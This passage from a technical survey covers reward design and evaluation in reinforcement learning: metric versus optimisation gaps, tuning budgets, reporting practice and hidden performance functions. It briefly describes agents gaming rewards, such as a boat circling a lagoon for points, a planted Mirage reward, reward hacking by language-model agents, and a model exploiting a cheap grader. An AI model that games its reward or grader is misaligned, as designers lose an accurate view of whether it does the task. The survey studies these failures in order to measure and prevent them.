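Ratner and colleagues use the same idea to make reward design easier. A designer normally looks for one reward that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. The program then looks for true rewards that would explain all of them, by multiplying the probabilities that a possible true reward would lead the designer to write each one. The robot plans with the average of the possible true rewards.

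One study compared separate and joint reward design on a grid with 30 people recruited online, and another used a robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and fragile objects. Across both studies, separate design took 51.4 percent less time than joint design, and its rewards led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. In follow-up tests that varied the number and difficulty of the environments, the gains were smaller, at 25.7 percent less time and 43.6 percent less regret. Separate design helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise did about as well as joint design.

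In the grid study, participants saw the best trajectory in each environment and had to write a reward that reproduced it. This made it possible to measure regret, but it also meant that participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. The inference can also only consider true rewards built from features that somebody has listed. If wet roads are not among them, the program can't represent uncertainty about wet roads.

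### Building a reward from stated objectives

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts with the choice of features. Its three-stage process begins with a description of the task in ordinary language.

In the first stage, the designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" matters because it saves time, and "avoid tolls" because it saves money. The designer then chooses a measurable quantity for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds or cost in dollars.

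The second stage removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a graph of which quantities cause which others and assigns each a measurement cost. A quantity is covered if the reward includes it or if all its direct causes are covered. Finding the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything is equivalent to the minimum-cut problem in networks, which can be solved efficiently.

The last stage sets the weights by asking a person to choose between hypothetical outcomes. When the only terms are time and money, each answer narrows the possible value of a minute. If the person would pay $5 to save ten minutes but would not pay $10, a minute is worth between 50 cents and a dollar, and the next question can be about $7.50. With $n$ terms, each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than $n$. Knox and colleagues had earlier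 suggested setting the weights by expressing every outcome in money instead. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

Shi and Knox report no experiments. Their second stage replaces an outcome with its causes, and this may put back into the reward the kind of advice that check 1 tests for. For example, they measure collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, but an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian also produces a high peak. Using a weighted sum also restricts the reward. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. A reward proportional to progress scores them equally, though most passengers would much prefer the second. Changing the weight on progress can't fix this, so the designer has to measure something else.

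### Trajectories that nobody compared

All these methods test a reward on particular trajectories, moves or environments, but training searches for whatever behavior earns the most reward. If someone had ranked only ordinary races in CoastRunners, the game's score might have passed every check, because none of those races would have shown the boat circling in the lagoon.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this weakness. It equals the true reward for their maze everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. When they sampled moves from an expert, who never went near that spot, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005. With random moves it was 0.017, lower than for any of the four learned rewards. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored about −30, as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward.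 The distance rose to 0.40 only when the sample mixed expert and random moves, which took the agent past the wall and then off the direct path.

Varied samples therefore help. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents at different stages of training, and human demonstrations are another source. A designer can also invent trajectories by asking how an agent might collect each term of the reward repeatedly, but a strong algorithm may still find a trajectory that nobody imagined.

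### Rewards that rank well and train badly

A reward can also pass every check and still be hard to learn from. Two rewards with an EPIC distance of zero can differ greatly in how fast an agent learns from them, because EPIC is designed to ignore shaping. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they measured whether their rewards were aligned, not whether agents could learn from them.

One reward in Muslimani and colleagues' user study gives 10 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. This is the performance metric multiplied by ten, so without discounting it ranks all trajectories exactly as the metric does. The team trained three algorithms on this reward with 18 combinations of settings each, and the agents finished with an average of about 50 steps without hunger per episode. The best policy averages about 96 in the layout for which the team calculated it.

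## Designing experiments that separate objective from feedback

A trained agent's score combines losses from the feedback with losses from learning, so it can make a reward look better or worse than it is. An experiment has to separate these two sources of loss.

### Splitting the lost performance

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the performance metric $F$, $\pi^*_l$ the best policy for the training objective, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the agent learned. Subtracting $F(\pi^*_l)$ and adding it back splits the total loss in two:

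$$F(\pi^*) - F(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{F(\pi^*) - F(\pi^*_l)}_{\text{metric gap}} + \underbrace{F(\pi^*_l) - F(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation gap}}.$$

Suppose the best possible score is 100, and one algorithm learns from two different rewards.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best policy for this reward | 80 | 100 |
| Score of the learned policy | 78 | 70 |
| Metric gap | 20 | 0 |
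| Optimisation gap | 2 | 30 |
| Total loss | 22 | 30 |

A designer who needs an agent today should use the one trained on reward A, which scores 78, rather than the one trained on reward B, which scores 70. But reward B describes the task better, because an agent that learned it perfectly would score 100, compared with 80 for reward A. A team with time to improve its algorithm could therefore gain up to 30 points with reward B but only 2 with reward A.

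The metric gap can't be negative, since no policy scores higher than $\pi^*$, but the optimisation gap can, because $\pi^*_l$ is the best policy for the training objective and other policies may score higher on $F$. Perfect learning on reward A would produce 80 points, but if training had stopped at a policy that scores 85, the optimisation gap would be −5. In CoastRunners, a boat that never discovered the lagoon might finish the race, and a better algorithm that found the lagoon would then make the result worse.

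To tell whether such an agent has learned its reward well, the designer needs a separate measurement on the training objective, $F_l(\pi^*_l) - F_l(\hat\pi)$, which is never negative.

The split is ambiguous if several policies tie for the best score on the training objective but score differently on $F$. In the extreme case, where the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, and the metric gap could be anything from zero to the full range of scores on $F$. When policies tie like this, it is better to report the range of possible gaps.

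### Finding the reference policies

In a small environment, a program can calculate both best policies exactly, as van Seijen's team did for its gridworlds. Another approach is to build larger tasks with known solutions. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses tasks where the lowest possible discounted cost from each state, $V^*(s)$, is available for comparison. It runs the agent for $T$ steps and calculates

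$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}c_{T-1} + \gamma^T V^*(s_T)\big] - V^*(s_0)}{|V^*(s_0)| + \epsilon},$$

where $c_k$ is the cost at step $k$ and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The term $\gamma^T V^*(s_T)$ stands for the costs after the test stops, so a perfect agent scores zero even in a short test. It also assumes perfect behaviour from step $T$ on, which flatters an agent that would fail later. If the agent trained on the same discounted cost, the result is its optimisation gap as a fraction of the optimal cost.

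For most tasks nobody knows the best policies, but a designer can still compare two rewards, A and B, by training an agent on each and scoring both policies under both rewards. Suppose the agent trained on A has the higher true return. If its policy also scores higher under B, then the agent trained on B failed to find a policy that B ranks above its own, so learning is at least part of the problem. If its policy scores lower under B, then B ranks the two policies in the wrong order. More training on B could then make the agent worse, though this doesn't prove that B has a metric gap, since the best policy under B may still have the highest true return.

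*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) makes the split theoretically for agents that train on a discounted sum when $F$ is the undiscounted total. Its upper bound on the lost performance has three terms. Two shrink to zero as the agent's discounted value estimates become accurate, but the third doesn't depend on how well the agent learns.

### A procedure

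The following steps keep the two kinds of loss apart in practice.

1. **Fix $F$ before training anything.** Write down the outcome to measure, the length of a test run, the evaluation discount and what ends an episode. Decide also whether $F$ scores the finished policy or the speed of learning. Muslimani and colleagues measured both, using the final return and the area under the learning curve. The split into two gaps applies to finished policies.

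2. **Log the true return and the training return separately**, at the same checkpoints. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting both whenever a designer adds shaping. They warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent could reach, and a designer who sees only the faster learning may take it for an improvement.

3. **Use the same $F$ and evaluation discount for every method.** An agent that earns 1 point per step forever has a discounted return of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. If two researchers each score this agent with their own training discount, it will seem to be ten times better in one laboratory than in the other.

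4. **Give every method the same budget for tuning its reward.** Count all the training runs, including those that somebody abandoned after a quick look. The budget should cover the algorithm's settings as well, because Dierkes and colleagues found that the best settings depend on the reward weights and the best weights depend on the settings.

5. **Keep the final test environments or graders out of tuning.** Use one set to choose rewards and settings, and open the other only when those choices are final.

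Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, had to apply the first step to MiniGrid-Memory, a standard maze. Its built-in reward is higher the sooner the agent reaches the right object, so it mixes success with speed. They instead measured performance by checking whether the agent's final position was correct, a criterion that stays the same whatever reward the agent trained on.

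Equal budgets can be hard to define. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares language models trained with and without discounting. Discounting leads to shorter answers, so after the same number of passes through the questions, the discounted model has been trained on less text. The paper adjusts the number of answers per question to make the total text comparable, but only where the difference seemed to matter. Choosing the unit of comparison in advance would be safer, since a researcher who decides case by case can unintentionally favour one method.

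### Crossing algorithms with rewards

Two algorithms may swap ranks under another reward even with a fixed $F$ and equal budgets, as the full and reduced methods did in the ablation example. Finding out requires training every algorithm on every reward. In this invented example, the first row repeats the learned scores from above, and a second algorithm has learned from the same rewards.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
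|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 78 | 70 |
| Algorithm 2 | 66 | 90 |

Algorithm 1 scores 12 points higher than algorithm 2 under reward A and 20 points lower under reward B. A researcher who trained algorithm 1 on A and algorithm 2 on B would get scores of 78 and 90 and couldn't tell whether the algorithm or the reward caused the difference.

The effect of changing the algorithm depends on the reward, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is the difference between the two differences, $(78-66) - (70-90) = 32$. With no interaction, this difference would be zero.

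The metric gap can't explain this interaction if both algorithms have the same training objective under each reward. Each score is

$$100 - \text{metric gap of the reward} - \text{optimisation gap of the pair}.$$

Under reward A, both algorithms lose the same 20 points to the metric gap, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining loss comes from optimisation, with gaps of 2 and 14 points under reward A and 30 and 10 under reward B. But algorithms often differ in their discount factor, entropy bonus or normalisation, and then each has its own training objective and may have its own metric gap.

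If the ranking of two algorithms reverses when the reward changes, a researcher who calls one better should say under which reward. If the reward is a fixed part of the problem, only that reward's column matters. If each team may choose its own reward, the fair comparison is between the best results, 78 and 90, provided both teams had the same tuning budget and the scores come from fresh tests. The averages, 74 and 78, are useful only if the two rewards represent the range that future users will choose from.

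An interaction without a reversal is a weaker result. It may mean only that one algorithm's advantage is larger under one reward, and it can depend on the scale of measurement. In one of their mazes, Malegaonkar and colleagues found that an exploration bonus brought the success rates of different neural networks closer together. The effect nearly disappeared on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. Rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can't remove a reversal between the four scores in a table like the one above.

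Interactions also take more runs to measure. If each score in the table has an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error is about 4.2 for the difference between two scores and 6 for the interaction, which combines all four. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a single difference therefore takes twice as many runs per cell.

### A performance function that the agent can't see

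*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced an early set of environments that separate the objective from the feedback. Each small grid has a reward function $R$, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function $R^*$, which scores what the designers actually want.

In one grid, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A box blocks the shortest route, and an agent that takes this route pushes the box irreversibly into a corner. The hidden function subtracts 10 points for this. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent could still move it back, but the visible reward gives no reason to take that route.

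Leike and colleagues call such tasks specification problems, because $R$ and $R^*$ differ. In their robustness problems the two are identical, so a difference between them can't explain a poor result, although the agents' own discounting could still leave a metric gap. They tested two deep learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden functions of the specification problems, as expected, since neither could find out what $R^*$ was. A low hidden score in these tasks is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm is bad at learning.

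Researchers still use the design, now with language models as agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports hidden and observed reward in separate columns. It also reports results for each random seed, which matters because they can vary between seeds. In a robustness task where the environment changes after training, one agent's average over 100 episodes ranged from about −47 to −27 across five seeds.

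Hiding $F$ from a language model takes more care, because the model reads a description of the task. The descriptions in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) therefore never mention safety. One grid contains an item worth 5 points that makes 90 percent of the agent's later actions random. The description calls it an "item" and gives its value, but the hidden score deducts those 5 points.

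### Rewards that keep the same best policy

Gridworlds of this kind include the metric gap by design. Malegaonkar and colleagues instead changed the reward while trying to keep the best policy the same, so that any change in performance would come from learning.

Their main task was MysteryPath, a grid with an invisible path to a visible goal. An agent that steps off the path goes back to the start, and the path stays the same until the episode ends after at most 128 steps. The agent has to discover the path by trial and error and remember it. The team trained six kinds of neural network, five of which had a memory, with no exploration bonus or with one of two bonuses. They repeated this for four rewards, with ten runs for each combination:

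- The sparse reward is 1 for reaching the goal.
- The penalty reward also subtracts 1/128 for each step off the path.
- The aligned reward gives 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.
- The distractor reward adds 0.1/128 to the sparse reward each time the agent returns to a square it already knows.

The measure of performance was always the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

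For the distractor, the team checked that collecting the small rewards could never be worth more than succeeding. With $\gamma = 0.995$, an agent that collected one at every step forever would earn

$$\frac{0.1/128}{1-0.995} \approx 0.156,$$

well below the 1 point for the goal. The goal comes later and so counts for less, but even at step 128 it is still worth about 0.53.

The team argues that the penalty leaves the best return unchanged because an agent can avoid every fall. That is true only if the agent already knows the path. An agent that has to discover the path will usually fall a few times, so its best expected return is a little lower. For example, one network fell about seven times per episode with a bonus and lost 0.055 points as a result, but it reached the goal about 60 percent of the time, so searching for the path was still far better than standing still.

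These are the success rates, in percent, of three of the networks without a bonus and with E3B, a bonus for observations unlike those earlier in the episode. GRU is an older kind of memory network than the other two.

| Reward | GRU | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 14 → 18 | 16 → 56 | 17 → 63 |
| Penalty | 0 → 17 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 58 |
| Aligned | 31 → 18 | 75 → 61 | 67 → 65 |
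| Distractor | 3 → 18 | 7 → 55 | 2 → 62 |

With RetNet, the bonus added 40 percentage points under the sparse reward and subtracted 14 under the aligned reward. Testing only one of these rewards would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

The penalty row shows a nearly pure optimisation gap. Without a bonus, every network learned to stay on known safe squares until time ran out. The penalties stopped when the falls did, so the training return would have risen towards zero while the success rate was zero. A designer who logged only the training return could have mistaken that rise for progress.

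The team also estimated how much of the variation in success on MysteryPath each factor explained, using the five networks with memory. The choice of network explained 27 percent, the bonus 19, the reward 19, and the interaction between bonus and reward 16. These shares depend on which rewards the team included, and would be different without the penalty reward, under which no network learned to reach the goal unless it had a bonus.

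The study doesn't fully meet the requirement of equal tuning. The team chose the strength of the bonus by testing E3B on MysteryPath, then used the same value for the other bonus, NovelD, and for all the rewards. At this setting, NovelD's bonus per step was only about a ninth of E3B's. Under the aligned reward, E3B lowered the average success of the five memory networks from 49 to 39 percent, while NovelD raised it slightly, to 51 percent. A weaker E3B bonus might have done less harm, so the result may not hold for E3B at other strengths.

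### Judging by runtime

Two studies from 2025 measured how long a program takes, which is easy to define and hard to exploit. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained an agent to control a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for a solution by repeatedly changing and recombining candidates. The program had to find a hidden string of $n$ bits. In each round, the agent saw how many bits of the best candidate were right and chose how many new candidates to produce. $F$ was the expected number of candidates the program evaluated before it found the string. The problem suits this kind of experiment because mathematicians have derived a good policy for it, and earlier researchers had found a nearly optimal one.

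The basic reward for each round was $r_t = \Delta f_t - E_t$, where $\Delta f_t$ is the increase in the number of correct bits and $E_t$ is the number of candidates evaluated. If a run starts with $f_0$ correct bits and finishes, the undiscounted return is

$$\sum_t (\Delta f_t - E_t) = (n - f_0) - \text{runtime}.$$

The agent can't influence $n - f_0$, so without discounting, this reward ranks policies exactly as $F$ does, provided the runs finish. Any loss is then an optimisation gap. With discounting, there may also be a metric gap.

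A follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025), tested each of three rewards with five discount factors. The rewards were the basic reward, the basic reward divided by $n$, and the basic reward plus a negative constant whose size the program set automatically. The table shows some of the results for DDQN with $n = 100$. Runtime is in evaluations per bit, and the last two columns give the area between the learning curve and the mathematicians' policy. Lower is better in every column.

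| Reward | Runtime, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Runtime, $\gamma = 1$ | Area, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Area, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.44 | 5.50 | 4.32 | 0.99 |
| Divided by $n$ | 5.84 | 5.40 | 3.64 | 1.28 |
| Shifted | 5.44 | 5.63 | 0.34 | 4.26 |

The nearly optimal policy has a runtime of 5.31. Shifting the reward cut the runtime by 15 percent at the usual discount of 0.99, but lengthened it by 2 percent, or 0.13, without discounting. That increase is small, and the runtimes are those of the best policies found, a selection that favours lucky ones. The area under the learning curve doesn't depend on picking the best policy and shows the same reversal much more clearly.

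Dividing the reward by $n$ can't change which policy is best, so any effect must come from how the agent learns. The effect of the shift is harder to interpret. Adding a constant to each reward changes the agent's value estimates more when $\gamma$ is closer to 1. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this made learning unstable, but the gradients they tracked grew large and then settled. Another possible cause is that the shift changes which policy is best, because runs take different numbers of rounds. Without discounting, a penalty per round favours policies that finish in fewer rounds by evaluating more candidates in each, even if they don't evaluate fewer candidates in total. Calculating the best policy for the shifted reward would show how much of the loss is a metric gap.

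The same experiment also compares two algorithms. With the basic reward and no discounting, PPO took 6.64 evaluations per bit and DDQN took 5.50. Both had the same task reward and discount, so nearly all of PPO's extra loss should come from optimisation. The team then spent about a week searching for better PPO settings, which made training more stable but gave a slightly worse policy at this size than the default settings. PPO still did worse than DDQN despite more tuning, which strengthens the conclusion. But the team tested PPO only with the first two rewards, so one combination of algorithm and reward remains untested.

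The first of the two studies also shows why test problems should stay out of tuning. The team worked out a formula for the shift on strings of 50 to 300 bits. At 100 bits, combining the shift with division by $n$ gave the best learned policy, with a runtime of 538 against 542 for the shift alone. When they applied the same formula at 500 bits, the combination took 3,593 evaluations, more than the shift alone (3,040) and more than the mathematicians' policy restricted to the same choices as the agent (3,271). A researcher who had stopped at 100 bits would have recommended the combination, which doesn't beat the mathematicians' policy on larger problems.

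### What to report

Readers can check whether a study separated the objective from the feedback only if it describes both. Castro makes six recommendations, with the Atari games as his example:

- State how the code corresponds to the formal problem, including what counts as a state, an action and the end of an episode. In his tests, changing how many frames each action lasted, or how many frames the agent saw at once, had a large effect on DQN's scores.
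- Report all training discounts and the evaluation discount. Training discounts may differ between methods, but the evaluation discount must not.
- Report the length of the experiment and the reason for choosing it. Published Atari experiments range from 100,000 agent steps to 50 million, and the ranking of algorithms can depend on the length.
- List the environments used for tuning and those used for evaluation, which ideally don't overlap, and compare algorithms only on the second list.
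- Put less weight on averages over many games and analyse each game.
- Choose benchmarks that researchers understand well, that are varied and easy to extend, and that the experimenters didn't design to suit their own method.

Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the subset. This supports the fourth and fifth recommendations. Analysing each game separately risks false positives. If two equally good agents play 60 games, testing each game at the 5 percent level will produce about three "significant" differences by chance. Results for individual games are most convincing when the researchers predicted in advance where a method would help.

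For the last recommendation, Castro favours games that professionals made for people to enjoy, partly because tasks built for reinforcement learning may have faulty rewards. But CoastRunners was also made for people, and its score failed as a measure of racing. Using independently made games protects against a designer who favours one method, but the score can still measure the wrong thing.

For experiments on feedback, a report should also give every reward term and its weight, any clipping or normalisation, and the number of reward functions the team tried for each method. Without that last number, a reader can't tell whether each method got the same amount of reward tuning.

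### When F is unknown, costly or faulty

All of this assumes that somebody can write down and calculate $F$. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that outside their gridworlds, the performance function exists only implicitly, in what the designer wants. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a metric for driving matches the interests of the people it affects. Those people include passengers, pedestrians, residents and regulators, and the right weights may differ by region.

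A researcher who can't settle on one $F$ can test whether the conclusion depends on the choice. Suppose one driving policy takes 20 minutes and brakes hard once, while another takes 18 minutes and brakes hard four times. If only time and hard braking matter, the first is better whenever avoiding each hard brake is worth more than 40 seconds of travel time. Reporting this threshold lets readers apply their own values. If one policy is faster and brakes hard less often, it is better however readers weigh the two. If people disagree about which quantities matter, they can still compare pairs of trajectories, and the researcher can report how often they prefer each method's results.

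Sometimes $F$ is clear but expensive, for example because experts have to read each answer. A researcher can then reasonably have a cheap grader score every answer and experts score a random sample. Suppose the grader gives a model's 10,000 answers an average of 0.80. On the 200 answers that experts also score, the grader's average is 0.81 and the experts' average is 0.66. The grader's average was 0.15 too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 0.65. The researcher needs a new sample for every model, because a model that has learned to exploit the grader will need a larger correction than one that hasn't.

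A smaller set of tests can also save money. Castro describes work that selected 5 or 10 Atari games whose results predict performance on the full set. Such a selection depends on the agents that existed at the time, and a new kind of agent may not follow the same pattern, so a final test on the full set is still worthwhile.

The hardest case is when $F$ is itself a proxy. The metric gap and optimisation gap measure losses relative to $F$, so both can be zero while the agent fails at what the designer wants. Even the hidden performance functions in the gridworlds have this weakness. One gridworld tests whether an agent will let people interrupt it, and its performance function counts reward only from episodes without an interruption. Leike and colleagues call this an imperfect approximation, which can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

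It helps to have a second measure that was not used in training or tuning and is unlikely to share the first one's faults. For a coding agent scored by software tests, a programmer could judge a random sample of the solutions. If the two measures rank the methods differently, the researcher should look at the cases behind the difference before deciding which method is better. If the researcher then corrects $F$ and scores the saved policies again, a method whose reward was tuned to the faulty version may also need to be retuned, with the same new budget as the others.
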